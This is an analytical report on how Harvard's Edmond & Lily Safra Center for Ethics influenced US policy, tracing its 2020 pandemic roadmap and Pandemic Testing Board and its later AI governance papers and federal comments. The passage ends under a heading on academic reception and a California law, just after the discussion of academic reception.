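# The influence of Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics on technology and AI policy

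## What the center is, which technology work is its own, and how influence can be shown

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics is a research and teaching center at Harvard University. Harvard founded it in 1986 as the Program in Ethics and the Professions, after the university's president, Derek Bok, argued that students needed courses on the moral problems they would face in their working lives. It was Harvard's first "interfaculty initiative", drawing people from several of the university's schools, though it is now administratively part of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. According to its *2022-2023 Annual Report*, the center's mission is to improve how people teach and study ethics, to encourage good habits of moral reasoning and public debate, and to make its members' work useful to the public. It mostly runs fellowships, seminars and public lectures and designs courses, while policy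 work is a smaller and more recent part of its activity.

The center has had four directors. Bok recruited the first, the political theorist Dennis Thompson, from Princeton, and he stayed until 2008. Lawrence Lessig, a scholar of internet law, led the center from 2009 to 2015 and campaigned against what he called institutional corruption. Danielle Allen, a political theorist, was director from 2015 until June 30, 2023. The technology papers that matter for US policy come mainly from her last year. Eric Beerbohm, a professor of government who had already run the center's graduate and undergraduate fellowships, took over on July 1, 2023.

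Until 2022 the center was called the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, after the banker whose foundation supports it. That year it added the name of Lily Safra, the philanthropist, and celebrated the change on September 10. Papers from 2020, including the pandemic roadmap (a plan for reopening the country through mass testing), carry the old name, and the technology papers of 2023 carry the new one. Some catalogs also write "and" instead of the ampersand, and at least one partner writes "Centre". Searching government documents for only one form of the name will therefore miss citations.

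### The technology work and where it went

Under Allen, the center's policy arm was the Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative (the Impact Initiative), which the center formed with Brown University's School of Public Health and New America, a think tank in Washington. The initiative worked on alternatives to sending police to emergency calls, measures of economic well-being, the use of ancestry in genetics, and what it called "responsible technology". In 2022-23 it brought in nearly $1 million of new funding, compared with nearly $5 million for the center's teaching projects.

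Early in 2023, as part of its responsible-technology work, the center launched a research network called Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality, or GETTING-Plurality. "Plurality" refers to the idea that human intelligence, and possibly artificial intelligence, comes in many forms, and that institutions should make use of this variety. The center's announcement, *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, named Allen as the leader. It listed among the network's subjects the governance of generative foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and how US agencies and international regulators could govern new technology and use it themselves. The network therefore had policy ambitions from the start. The university's news site ran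 almost the same text as *Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics launches research network*, so it does not independently confirm the announcement.

The network soon left the center. It now belongs to the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, Allen's group at the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. The Ash Center is a separate body within Harvard Kennedy School, with its own director and endowment. The history on its website gives only the year of the lab's arrival, 2023, but other records narrow the date.

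On April 17, 2023, the center was still presenting the network's output as its own in a notice headed *New GETTING-Plurality Research Network Brief* (2023), which links to posts on the network's website dated March 18 and March 20. *Plural Publics*, by Jain, Easterbrook and Weyl, Microsoft researchers who worked with the network, also calls the network a project of the center. That page is undated but was written after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. On August 28, however, the Hewlett Foundation, a large private funder, awarded the lab $1 million over 48 months, and its grant record, *Harvard University* (2023), places the lab inside the Ash Center and lists the governance of emerging technology as one of the lab's four areas of work. In November, The Harvard Crimson (2023), the student newspaper, described Allen as the lab's director.

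The Hewlett record does not mention GETTING-Plurality by name, so it dates the lab's technology program but is only indirect evidence of when the network moved. The center finished its 2022-23 annual report after Twitter became X in late July 2023, yet the report still describes the responsible-technology work in the present tense, as one of the center's own lines of work. The earliest document that places the network by name in the Allen Lab dates from January 2024. The network probably left with Allen in the summer of 2023, and the documents were updated later. For practical purposes, anything the network issued before July 1, 2023 can be treated as the Safra Center's work, and anything after August 28 as the Ash Center's. Items issued between those dates have to be attributed by their letterhead.

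The Impact Initiative closed during the following academic year. The staff wrote in the center's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (November 2024) that they had "offboarded each project" so that the research teams could continue elsewhere. The center's civics-education project moved out the same year, part of it to Harvard's education school and part to a new nonprofit. Beerbohm was by then an adviser on civil discourse to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and was rebuilding the center around that subject, with a first class of 27 fellows who lead discussions in student residences.

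The center continued some AI work but now aimed it at company directors and executives, reasoning that governments had yet to set comprehensive rules and that boards could act sooner. In June 2024 it held a Directors' AI Ethics Forum, and its *Publications* page has carried a blog called "AI Ethics for Business Leaders". The center hoped that good corporate practice would "pave the way for future government regulations", which is at best an indirect way to influence public policy. According to the center's 2026 news page, Embedded EthiCS, a Harvard program that puts ethics lessons into computer science courses, has moved to the center. This adds to the center's technology work, but the program is for teaching, and the center's new blog is about conversation across differences.

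### Whose work is whose

Because the network moved between the center and the Ash Center, it is easy to credit the wrong institution. The two share a street address, with the center in suite 520 and the Ash Center in suite 200. The philosophy archive PhilArchive lists the center as the publisher of Zalesne and Pyati's *Putting Flourishing First* (2023), a short brief on applying democratic values to technology. The Ash Center now hosts the same brief on its own site, where a reader could easily take it for an Ash Center publication.

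The fairest way to assign credit is by first publisher. Work that the center published counts as its own, wherever it is hosted now. Work that people began at the center but published elsewhere counts as shared. Later work by the Allen Lab counts as the Ash Center's.

The "shared" category gives the center credit for starting the network, but not for what the network did afterwards. The later work had other funders and other staff, and the center had by then turned to different subjects. A good deal of that work might never have happened without the center, but crediting the center for that reason would also let it claim everything its former fellows ever do, and by its own count there are about 900 of them.

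The rule matters most for the AI roadmap. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for governing the technology. It came out in January 2024, six months after Allen stepped down, and nearly everything on its opening pages points to the Ash Center. The cover reads "A product of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation", and the paper belongs to an Ash Center series. None of the six authors lists the ethics center as an affiliation. In the funding note, they trace the research to the network "at the Allen Lab" and thank the Omidyar Network, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY, Microsoft and the Ash Center.

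The paper's declarations complicate this. They state that it adapts or republishes material from two 2023 works published by the center, *Putting Flourishing First* and *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*, and draws on policy memos that the network had sent to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The AI roadmap is therefore shared work. Ideas already present in the two earlier works are the center's, while recommendations that first appear in January 2024 are the Ash Center's. The latter must include the passages responding to President Biden's executive order on AI, which was issued on October 30, 2023, four months after Allen left. The declarations don't date the memos, so each one needs to be checked separately.

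Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) published a later version in the journal *AI and Ethics* with a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen. This version counts the same way as the original. The comments that the GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) sent to OSTP on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan clearly belong to the Ash Center, even though the Safra Center named the network. The network sent them on the letterhead of the Allen Lab and the Ash Center, nearly two years after the move. The lab's current output also belongs to the Ash Center, whose *Allen Lab* page lists primers on publicly owned AI and on reform of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

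### Four levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a citation in a footnote to a change in the law. This report separates four levels because showing each one requires a different kind of record.

| Level | What happens | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Someone cites the work | A footnote, bibliography or news story that names it |
| Access | Officials hear it | A hearing transcript, an official calendar, a memo with a reply, an attendee's account |
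| Adoption | A government measure demonstrably draws on it | A citation attached to the provision itself, drafts or emails that show the borrowing, a statement by the drafter |
| Effect | The measure changes what happens | Spending, enforcement or outcome data, set against what would probably have happened anyway |

Access is the level people most often overrate. When OSTP or another agency publishes a request for information, anyone may answer, and a filed comment proves only that the agency received it. Showing that an official paid attention requires a reply, a meeting or a mention in the agency's summary. Effect is the hardest level to establish, since even a measure copied word for word from a paper may go unfunded or be repealed by a later administration before it does anything.

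The records can also miss real influence. A legislative aide can copy a paragraph from a white paper without citing it, and a phone call leaves no transcript. A missing record therefore does not prove that there was no influence, but anyone who claims influence still has to prove it.

A resemblance between a paper and a later law does not prove that the paper influenced the law, though inferring influence this way is the most common shortcut around that burden. A legislator and a professor may both have taken the idea from an earlier source or reacted to the same news. For example, the AI roadmap calls for an international agency modeled on the nuclear watchdog, the IAEA, but its reference list includes a June 2023 magazine article on what AI policy could learn from nuclear safety. If governments ever built such an agency, the roadmap would be one of many possible sources. Influence can also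 run the other way. The roadmap comments on the October 2023 executive order, so the order may have shaped the points on which the two documents agree.

A match between a paper and a bill is evidence of influence when the paper came first and the shared feature is odd, such as an unusual term or a specific number. A known contact between author and drafter makes the case much stronger. Broad agreement on audits, transparency or more technical staff in government is very weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 in 100 drafters who had read a certain paper would put an auditing requirement into an AI bill, and that 80 in 100 who had never heard of it would do so too. Finding the requirement in a bill then multiplies the odds that its drafter had read the paper by only 90/80, or 1.125, so odds of one to ten become roughly one to nine. If 20 in 100 readers would repeat a peculiar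 phrase from the paper and only 2 in 100 other people would use it, finding that phrase multiplies the odds by ten, so odds of one to ten become even.

The center's annual reports are reliable on dates, staff and closures, including the end of its own policy arm, which it had no reason to invent. They are weak evidence of effect, because the center writes them partly for its donors and rarely names the official or document that would let a reader check a claim. In the 2023-24 report, the center wrote that the Impact Initiative had produced COVID-19 roadmaps, manuals and data tools "adopted across government levels", but didn't name a government. It called its technology white papers "influential" without mentioning whom they had influenced. The technology entry has none of the checkable detail in the same report's entry on solitary confinement in immigration detention, which includes the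 title of a study, the newspapers that covered it, and testimony to a judiciary committee.

A report can also make the same work sound grander on one page than on another. In a farewell letter in the 2022-23 report, Allen wrote that the initiative had developed new measures of economic well-being in collaboration with the US Commerce Department. Forty pages later, the report describes the same work as a role leading a "sprint", a short burst of software development, in a program of the Census Bureau, which is part of the department. The invitation had come from a lab at New America, one of the initiative's founding partners. Allen's sentence is defensible, but a reader would picture a larger role. The report's page of "impact" figures has a similar weakness, because it counts fellows, events, journal articles and 103,000 impressions on X, which measure activity rather than influence. The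 report is also inconsistent about the number of faculty affiliates, giving 90 in Allen's letter and 120 on the impact page.

The center's *Annual & Special Reports* page goes back to 1986-87 but has no separate report for 2019-20, the academic year in which the center published its best-known policy work, the pandemic roadmap.

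## The 2020 pandemic roadmap as a test case

The pandemic roadmap is the clearest test of the center's influence because it recommended a federal body with a distinctive name, and a president later created a body with that name. The roadmap was mainly a public health plan, but it also proposed rules for smartphone apps. The center set up the Impact Initiative to make that kind of rapid policy work permanent.

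### Mass testing in place of lockdown

The center's *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* (Allen, Block and colleagues, 2020) argued that the United States could lift its stay-at-home orders before a vaccine arrived if it found and isolated infected people fast enough. Under the proposed method, called testing, tracing and supported isolation, health workers would test people with symptoms and people in exposed jobs such as nursing, then find and test everyone an infected person had recently met. Those who tested positive would isolate, with job protection, health care and material help. A plan from Johns Hopkins University would have quarantined contacts who seemed healthy without testing them. Allen, Block and colleagues estimated that 20 to 40 percent of cases had no symptoms, so they wanted to test these contacts too.

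*Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* called for 5 million tests a day by early June (an appendix gives late June) and 20 million a day by late July, and acknowledged that even 20 million might be too few. The United States averaged 143,000 tests a day in the first half of April, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *National Covid-19 Testing Action Plan* (2020), so the June target required a 35-fold increase in under two months.

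The number of tests the country needed depended heavily on contact tracing. With good tracing, the paper estimated, about 20 tests a day for every infected person would control the disease. If one essential worker in a thousand was infected, 2 million tests a day would protect that whole workforce. If tracing failed, avoiding another lockdown would require testing all of those workers about twice a week, or 36 million tests a day.

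The authors estimated that the testing program would cost $50 billion to $300 billion over two years, compared with $100 billion to $350 billion for each month of lockdown. Even with the highest testing cost and the lowest lockdown cost, the program would pay for itself by preventing three months of lockdown. This calculation assumes that testing would replace lockdowns, which the authors could not promise.

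The Rockefeller Foundation supported the roadmap and signed it as an institutional affiliate, but did not adopt the center's numbers. Its own plan, published a day later, aimed for 3 million tests a week within eight weeks and 30 million a week within six months. The six-month target is about 4.3 million a day, less than the center wanted by June. The foundation also reported that almost nobody with experience in the diagnostics industry thought 20 million to 30 million tests a day were possible within five months.

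The roadmap received plenty of press coverage. Allen had discussed the 5-million figure on the television program *This Week* the day before publication, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *US Should Produce 5M COVID-19 Tests Day Before Opening Economy* (2020). National Review remarked on the range of authors, who included the editor of a pro-Trump journal, a libertarian economist and the head of the center-left New America. CoinDesk's *How a Crypto Guru Shaped Harvard's Roadmap for Reopening the US Economy* focused on Glen Weyl, the Microsoft researcher who helped lead the project.

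ABC News' *'Road Map' to Recovery Report* (2020) attributed the call for testing to more than 45 experts, but the roadmap has 22 authors. ABC probably added the 26 people whom the authors thanked by name for advice, although the authors expressly declined to say whether those people agreed with them. The coverage clearly shows that the roadmap got attention, the lowest of the four levels of influence, but it also made the consensus look broader than it was.

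### Contact-tracing apps and privacy

The roadmap came closest to technology policy in its section on apps. Allen and colleagues described a voluntary app that would use Bluetooth or GPS to work out which phones had been near each other. When a user tested positive, an official at the testing agency would report the result to the app, which would alert people who had recently been in the same places and advise them to get tested. The app would supplement human contact tracers, and Allen and colleagues wanted the country to hire at least 100,000 of them.

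They hoped that more than 70 percent of the population would install it. They cited one study that put the minimum useful share at 40 percent and another at 60 to 80 percent. Only 81 percent of Americans owned a smartphone, so roughly six in seven owners would have had to install it voluntarily. The proposal was for Medicare and Medicaid to supply simple phones or Bluetooth devices to people who wanted to take part but had no suitable phone.

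In return for such wide use, the roadmap called for strict rules, ideally set by "pre-emptive legislation". Apps should protect privacy as far as possible, developers should publish the code so that regulators and outsiders could audit it, and nobody should use the data commercially. The roadmap described the joint tracing system that Apple and Google had just announced as promising if it came with clear oversight. It also raised concerns about immunity certificates, which it said would probably violate the constitutional right to equal protection unless everyone had equal access to a virus test and a recent negative result gave the same freedom of movement.

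One companion paper, *Outpacing the Virus*, which Vi Hart of Microsoft and others published through the center on April 3, was about using digital tools against the virus while limiting the risks to privacy. In another, *Federalism Is an Asset*, Allen, Slaughter and colleagues argued that a national testing program needed both central direction and state and local action.

There is little evidence that governments adopted the proposed app rules. The Rockefeller Foundation also preferred voluntary apps, but it wanted a national system in which certain settings could require people to show their infection status. Joe Biden's campaign advisers later mentioned "privacy-protecting technology" for contact tracing, but that phrase is too common to trace to any one paper. The center claims success for its pandemic work but doesn't cite a privacy law or agency rule. The available evidence therefore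 shows, at most, that the app proposals received attention.

### Who thought of the Pandemic Testing Board

As its main institutional proposal, the roadmap called for a Pandemic Testing Board, which it compared to the War Production Board that directed American industry during the Second World War. Research for the roadmap had found that every firm in the testing supply chain blamed another. Test makers doubted that anyone would order more tests, while technology firms saw little point in building tracing tools without tests. The roadmap concluded that a central authority had to set targets and make each part of the chain meet them.

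The Pandemic Testing Board would have at most nine members, from business, labor, universities and government. It could buy supplies and order companies to produce them, much as the president can under the Defense Production Act. It would publish its contracts immediately and report to Congress at least monthly. Its contractors could not buy back their own shares or raise their chief executives' pay. The president could appoint the members, or Congress could let the states form the board through an interstate compact. Hansmann and Sitaraman (2020) worked out the interstate version in *Designing an Interstate Compact for a Pandemic Testing Board*, a May 4 paper for the center.

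The proposal is older than the roadmap. *The best way out of this pandemic is to massively scale up testing* (Allen, 2020), a Washington Post column of April 10, described the board by name and made the same wartime comparison. Allen wrote that she, Weyl, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the editor Julius Krein had already sent the idea to Republican and Democratic members of Congress. On April 21 the Rockefeller Foundation recommended such a board, praised the center for outlining the options and reprinted the four authors' proposal. This helps confirm where the idea came from, although the foundation also backed the roadmap and had listed Allen as a contributor to its own plan.

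Biden's earliest known call for a board came the same day. In his campaign's *Statement on Trump Administration's failure to deliver for Wisconsin families* (2020), he asked Congress to establish a "Pandemic Testing Board". Six days later, his health advisers Emanuel, Katz and colleagues wrote in *Reopening Economy Hinges on Expanding Public Health Infrastructure, Testing* (2020) that he had "repeatedly called" for one and compared it to the War Production Board. There may therefore have been an earlier call, but it would have to predate April 10 for Biden to have been first.

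The center's group very probably originated the proposal, and the Biden campaign very probably took it from them, directly or through Rockefeller. The campaign's comparison of the pandemic to a war is weak evidence of this, since many people were making it, but the campaign also used the exact name from the proposal. In addition, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, contributed to the Rockefeller plan that reprinted the proposal and then signed the Biden advisers' statement. There is no acknowledgment from the campaign, however, since Emanuel and colleagues did not mention the center. The center also shares credit for the proposal with people outside it. Of the four people who wrote it, only Allen worked at the center, although Weyl co-chaired the center's COVID-19 project.

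### What two administrations did with it

The Trump administration heard the proposal and turned it down, according to *Failing the COVID Test* (Allen and Weyl 2022), a retrospective for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Allen and Weyl describe meeting analysts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in late March and early April. The analysts roughly calculated on the spot that about 5 million tests a day were needed, close to the Safra Center's figure, but said that none of their superiors had asked for such an estimate. Allen and Weyl write that the case for the board was on the president's desk on April 17, and that over the next eight days they spoke with Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser, and Brett Giroir, the official in charge of testing.

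If the account is accurate, it is strong evidence of access, and there are good reasons to believe most of it. It gives specific names and dates, and it acknowledges that the administration rejected the recommendations.

Allen and Weyl's explanation for the failure is more speculative. On April 27 the White House and the Biden campaign both released testing plans, and the White House then lost interest. Allen and Weyl argue that Trump could not politically adopt an idea Biden had already endorsed. If so, winning the campaign's support helped destroy the proposal's chances with the only people who could act on it in 2020. But the White House could have lost interest whatever Biden said. Kushner's associates indicated to Allen and Weyl that attention had moved to vaccines, which by their own account looked easier and more glamorous than a vast testing program.

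They also observe that Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, was structured much like their proposal for testing. The similarity is not enough to show that the government adopted their idea. Central control of a supply chain is a common response to an emergency, and the government had already put roughly half a billion dollars into Johnson & Johnson's vaccine work on March 30, before the board proposal reached the president.

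Biden kept the idea after winning the election. Flaherty and Nagle (2020) reported it in *Biden charts ambitious new plan to turn around pandemic* as part of his transition plan, again with the wartime comparison. In January, Tong (2021) found in *Biden plans federal board to surge COVID-19 testing* that the incoming team had given few specifics. Tong drew on Rockefeller's work and did not mention the center. Biden created the board through *Executive Order 13996* (2021) on January 21, 2021, his first full day in office.

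The new board had the proposed name but a much weaker design, closer to an interagency committee. According to the American Chiropractic Association's summary of the order, *President Biden's COVID-19 Related Executive Actions*, the White House coordinator for COVID-19 would chair the board, and the other members would come from executive departments. They would coordinate federal testing and make recommendations to the president. Allen's group had wanted a board that included business and labor and could place orders itself.

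A year later ProPublica, an investigative news organization, tried to find out what the board had done and found no press releases, hearings or announcements. The Department of Health and Human Services said the board met regularly and served as a forum for agencies involved in testing, but would not say who sat on it or what it had decided. Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar thanked in the roadmap for his advice, told ProPublica that if the board still existed it was "certainly very low profile". Congress had appropriated nearly $48 billion in 2021 for testing, tracing and related work, so lack of money does not explain the silence. The administration eventually mailed tests to households, but they were arriving as the omicron wave receded, and nothing connects that decision to the board. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Executive Order 13996*.

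The board therefore counts as adoption, but only of its name and general purpose. The evidence for this is strong but circumstantial, and doesn't include an acknowledgment by the people who drafted the order. There is no evidence that the board affected testing.

### The center's claims and the school materials

In the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics' *Annual Report 2020-2021*, Allen wrote that the white papers had "influenced the national COVID-19 response". The center later went further on its profile page, *Danielle Allen*, stating that her policies were adopted in federal legislation and an executive order. Her current page, Harvard University's *Danielle Allen*, makes the same claim but credits the team, which is fairer given how many outsiders wrote the papers.

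The executive order exists, and the claim about it is defensible as long as readers don't assume that Biden created the board the center had designed. The legislation is harder to identify, because neither profile names a law. Allen and Weyl cite with approval the testing provisions of the HEROES Act, a large relief bill the House passed in May 2020. But they also report that the bill stalled in the Senate and that the legislative commitment they wanted never came. Congress spent heavily on testing in 2020 and 2021, but many groups were asking for that money, so the spending alone can't show that the center's papers made a difference. Allen and Weyl themselves conclude that the country "failed to adopt" the plan in its 2020 response.

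The same annual report makes a smaller claim about schools that is easier to accept. After the first white papers, a center task force produced materials on preventing and controlling infection in schools, including a roadmap for reopening them safely. Allen's CV, on a Harvard site, lists a 2021 *Roadmap to Healthy Schools* published with the COVID Collaborative. According to the center, the US Department of Education's Safer Schools and Campuses Best Practices Clearinghouse included the task force's resources after a vetting process.

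This claim still comes from the center, but anyone can check it because the center names the agency and the collection. It also concerns the center's actual materials rather than an idea relayed by several other people. If the listing is as the center describes, it is a modest form of adoption, in which the department offered the materials to schools as good practice but did not make them a rule. It is unknown whether any school changed its ventilation, testing or isolation procedures because of them, so there is no evidence of effect here either.

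## What the technology and AI papers proposed, and who took them up

The pandemic roadmap gave its main idea a distinctive name, so the idea can be traced into an executive order. The influence of the center's technology papers is harder to trace, because their authors wrote mainly for researchers, funders and software developers, and offered principles more often than measures a government could enact. The AI roadmap of January 2024 contains such measures, but most of those measures first appeared after the work had moved to the Ash Center.

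### How AI Fails Us

The Impact Initiative published the earliest of these papers in December 2021 with the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy at Harvard Kennedy School, so the ethics center shares the credit for it. Of the seven authors, only Allen gave Harvard as an affiliation. The others included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Michael Jordan and Glen Weyl, who had worked on the pandemic roadmap.

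In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues objected to the leading AI laboratories' goal of building machines that match and then surpass human intelligence. They argued that the laboratories measured machines against people instead of looking for ways the two could complement each other, and prized machines that could work without human help. They said both habits concentrate power, because a laboratory that wants to show what a machine can do alone has reason to spend heavily on the machine and involve few people. Their main example was the $1 billion that Microsoft had invested through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. By their estimate, that was roughly as much investment per employee as the Soviet state planning agency directed in 1975.

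Siddarth and colleagues also made an economic argument. Between 1947 and 1987, new technology created about as much work as it displaced, and workers' share of US income held steady. After 1987, it displaced more than it created. They cited an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality, though they also blamed market power, weaker regulation and restrictive zoning. Their figures on displaced work stop in 2017, before the first large commercial language models, so applying them to general-purpose AI was a prediction.

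As an alternative they proposed "digital plurality", many smaller technologies that help people work and make decisions together, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's online public consultations. The proposal gave legislators little to adopt. The authors mostly wanted researchers and funders to move their money, and they thought regulation would treat only the symptoms. Making AI more ethical without changing its direction, they wrote, would be like diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. General-purpose models have since become far more capable, which weakens the authors' claim that the approach is unproductive, but their concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on that claim.

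### From blockchains to human flourishing

The Impact Initiative published the next paper, *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* (Allen, Frankel and colleagues, 2023), in March 2023, as the GETTING-Plurality network was starting up. It is more clearly the center's work, since three of its six authors were current or former fellows there and Allen was the director. The paper covers blockchains, the linked social networks known as the Fediverse, and other systems meant to reduce a few companies' control over digital life.

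They argued that these systems had brought about a "constitutional moment", a change in the social conditions on which political institutions rest, and that social media had already caused one. The American founders expected distance to keep people with extreme opinions apart, so they would have to work through elected representatives. Social media let those people find each other directly. Blockchains might replace property registries, notaries and identity documents, especially as AI made paper records easier to forge.

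The evidence for such a large change was uneven. The authors, writing soon after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, acknowledged that more than 46,000 people had lost over $1 billion to cryptocurrency scams in 15 months. But they stated that blockchains process more transactions than credit cards, which is wrong if it refers to the number of payments. Ethereum, the network in the article they cited, was handling about a million transactions a day, while Visa was handling hundreds of millions.

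The paper recommended "prudent vigilance", a principle from bioethics that lets experiments go ahead under continuing scrutiny. It applied the principle to digital identity, new ways of funding projects and organizations that run partly on software rules. The paper was meant to be a first bridge between academic philosophers and the people building the technology, so government was not its main audience. Price (2023), in *Building an ethical framework for decentralized social technologies*, summarized it for Digital Content Next, a trade association of publishers, before the end of the month.

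The paper had more influence inside the network. *Putting Flourishing First* reduced its reasoning to four propositions, which became the philosophical basis of the AI roadmap.

### What the AI roadmap proposed

The propositions are that technology should advance human flourishing, that people cannot flourish without autonomy, and that autonomy requires both democratic government and enough economic power to make real choices. Allen and colleagues connected these claims to "power-sharing liberalism", Allen's name for her own political theory. Liberals have traditionally been most concerned with protecting people from interference, through rights such as privacy and free speech. Allen gives equal weight to the rights to vote, run for office and help shape the rules of a community. She therefore wants governments to pass laws against biased or intrusive AI and also to use AI to give citizens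 more say and a larger part in the economy.

The four propositions are the center's clearest contribution to the roadmap, because they come from work it published in 2023. They are also the part least likely to have an identifiable effect on law, since the sponsor of almost any AI bill could say that the bill serves human flourishing.

The roadmap classifies risks in a more distinctive way. A "capabilities risk" comes from the AI system itself, as when a program trained on racially biased data recommends biased bail decisions. An "interaction risk" comes from how people and institutions respond to the system. For example, if judges hand more and more decisions to such a program, the public may lose confidence in the courts even if the program is accurate. Allen and colleagues thought the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by level of risk, paid too little attention to broader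 harms like this.

They also tried to settle a dispute between people who worry about harms AI already causes and people who worry about future catastrophes. They treated it as a problem of organization, not philosophy. Existing agencies could deal with discrimination, fraud and other present harms, while a new agency or task force watched for dangerous new abilities. This division of labor is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much money and political effort each side should get, which is a large part of their dispute. The proposal also marks a change since 2021, when *How AI Fails Us* questioned whether artificial general intelligence was a meaningful idea. By 2024 Allen and her new co-authors wanted federal officials to test leading models for "catastrophic or existential risks".

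The roadmap assigns governments six tasks:

- preventing or reducing harm from making and using AI
- detecting new capabilities and keeping them under human control
- stopping criminals and hostile states
- paying for public benefits that companies would neglect
- bringing technical and ethical expertise into government
- strengthening democratic institutions so that they can direct the technology

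The boldest proposal for the United States, from Allen and colleagues, is a federal regulator that would license laboratories whose research was likely to produce new capabilities. Licensed labs would have to evaluate their models continuously and meet security standards, and the regulator would set conditions for releasing a model with new capabilities. Allen and colleagues were inconsistent about who the regulator would be, favoring a free-standing body in one passage and giving the coordinating role to the Commerce Department in another.

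The roadmap recommends that every federal and state agency have an office that can recognize when AI tools are harming people. These offices would include ethics researchers and be modeled on the innovation lab at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Allen later suggested a different kind of office on a Harvard Kennedy School podcast early in the second Trump administration. Each governor would have a single office that used AI to make the state government more open and responsive. She called it a "GOAT office", for "greatest government of all time", and presented it as an answer to DOGE, the federal cost-cutting operation led by Elon Musk.

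Some of the smaller proposals are more unusual. Developers of low-risk apps could seek a safety certificate from an independent board supported by industry, which the authors compared to a "Vitamin Board". Another proposal would have countries promise not to be the first to use generative AI against civilians or digital infrastructure. A law or treaty that included one of these ideas would be better evidence of influence than another call for audits.

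### Four federal consultations

The GETTING-Plurality Research Network repeatedly sent its ideas to the federal government. In mid-2023 it answered a White House request for comments on national AI priorities with *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which introduces three memos, on democracy, national security and economic growth. New America helped with the economic memo. The security memo proposed ways to organize regulators and hazard tiers for different kinds of AI. The network sent the memos at about the time Allen left the center, so the center shares the credit for them.

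These memos had the best chance of influencing President Biden's executive order on AI, because they reached the White House a few months before he signed it. But the roadmap gives reason to doubt that they influenced it much. In it, Allen and colleagues complained that the order overlooked harms to democracy and political stability, the subject of one of the three memos, and that its section on hiring left out people trained in ethics. The security memo may have done better, but the European Commission had proposed its own risk tiers in 2021, so risk tiers in an American policy would not be evidence of the network's influence.

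A licensing law would also be hard to trace to the roadmap. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended a federal licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, eight months before the roadmap came out. Biden's order then required companies with enough computing power to report to the Commerce Department, but didn't give the department power to license them. Allen and colleagues approved of the reporting requirement and called for licensing as the next step. Congress has not passed a licensing law, and if it did, the roadmap would be one of several possible sources.

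The GETTING-Plurality Research Network next commented on draft federal guidance about the misuse of powerful AI models. In its *GETTING-Plurality Public Comment on U.S. AI Safety Institute Guidance*, the network praised the principle that developers should deal with risks before releasing a model. It objected that the draft left too much to each developer's own idea of acceptable risk and hardly addressed open-source models, which anyone can download. The network wanted developers to publish criteria in advance for blocking or withdrawing a model, and to protect employees who report safety problems before release as well as afterward. This advice was practical enough for an official to copy into the next draft, but the comment does not show whether anyone did.

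By 2025 the network was addressing a less sympathetic administration. In its comments on President Trump's AI Action Plan, it praised his 2019 order on AI and kept only some of the roadmap's proposals.

| Subject | AI roadmap, January 2024 | Comments on the AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI labs | A federal regulator licenses them | No licensing; some developers should have to test high-risk systems, and government should consider whether more regulation is needed |
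| Public computing | The Energy Department invests in computing power independent of private firms | Publicly owned AI infrastructure, defended as a matter of national security |
| International rules | Bodies modeled on the nuclear watchdog and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering | Only the Financial Action Task Force model |
| Technical graduates | Universities should expect them to do national service at some point | The same, in nearly the same words |
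| Elections | Ranked-choice or approval voting, and nonpartisan primaries | No voting reforms; more civic education |

The GETTING-Plurality Research Network may have left licensing out of its comments because of who would read them, rather than because its members had changed their minds. Allen, whom it did not name as a contributor, recommended licensing on the Kennedy School podcast around the same time. The network also asked the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute. That June, the Commerce Department kept the office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with less emphasis on safety.

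The White House received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, according to Mondaq, so any one submission was unlikely to be decisive. The network's comments also include a notice that the government may reuse them without attribution, so a missing citation in the plan is weak evidence of whether they were used. That spring, the GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) also responded to a National Science Foundation request about the national plan for AI research.

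The center and the network seem to have missed an earlier opportunity in April 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked how to hold AI developers accountable. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the request contained 34 questions and drew more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organizations. Web searches turn up no submission from the center or the network, although a search of the full docket would be stronger evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) devotes a chapter to points on which many commenters agreed. Given so much agreement, a general resemblance between the network's views and federal policy is to be expected.

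### Academic reception and a California law

Academics gave the roadmap a clearer reception. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the final 23-page version, by Allen and colleagues, in 2025. The network also held a workshop on the roadmap, with Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the ethics of technology, as commentator. Neither the publication nor the workshop involved a government.

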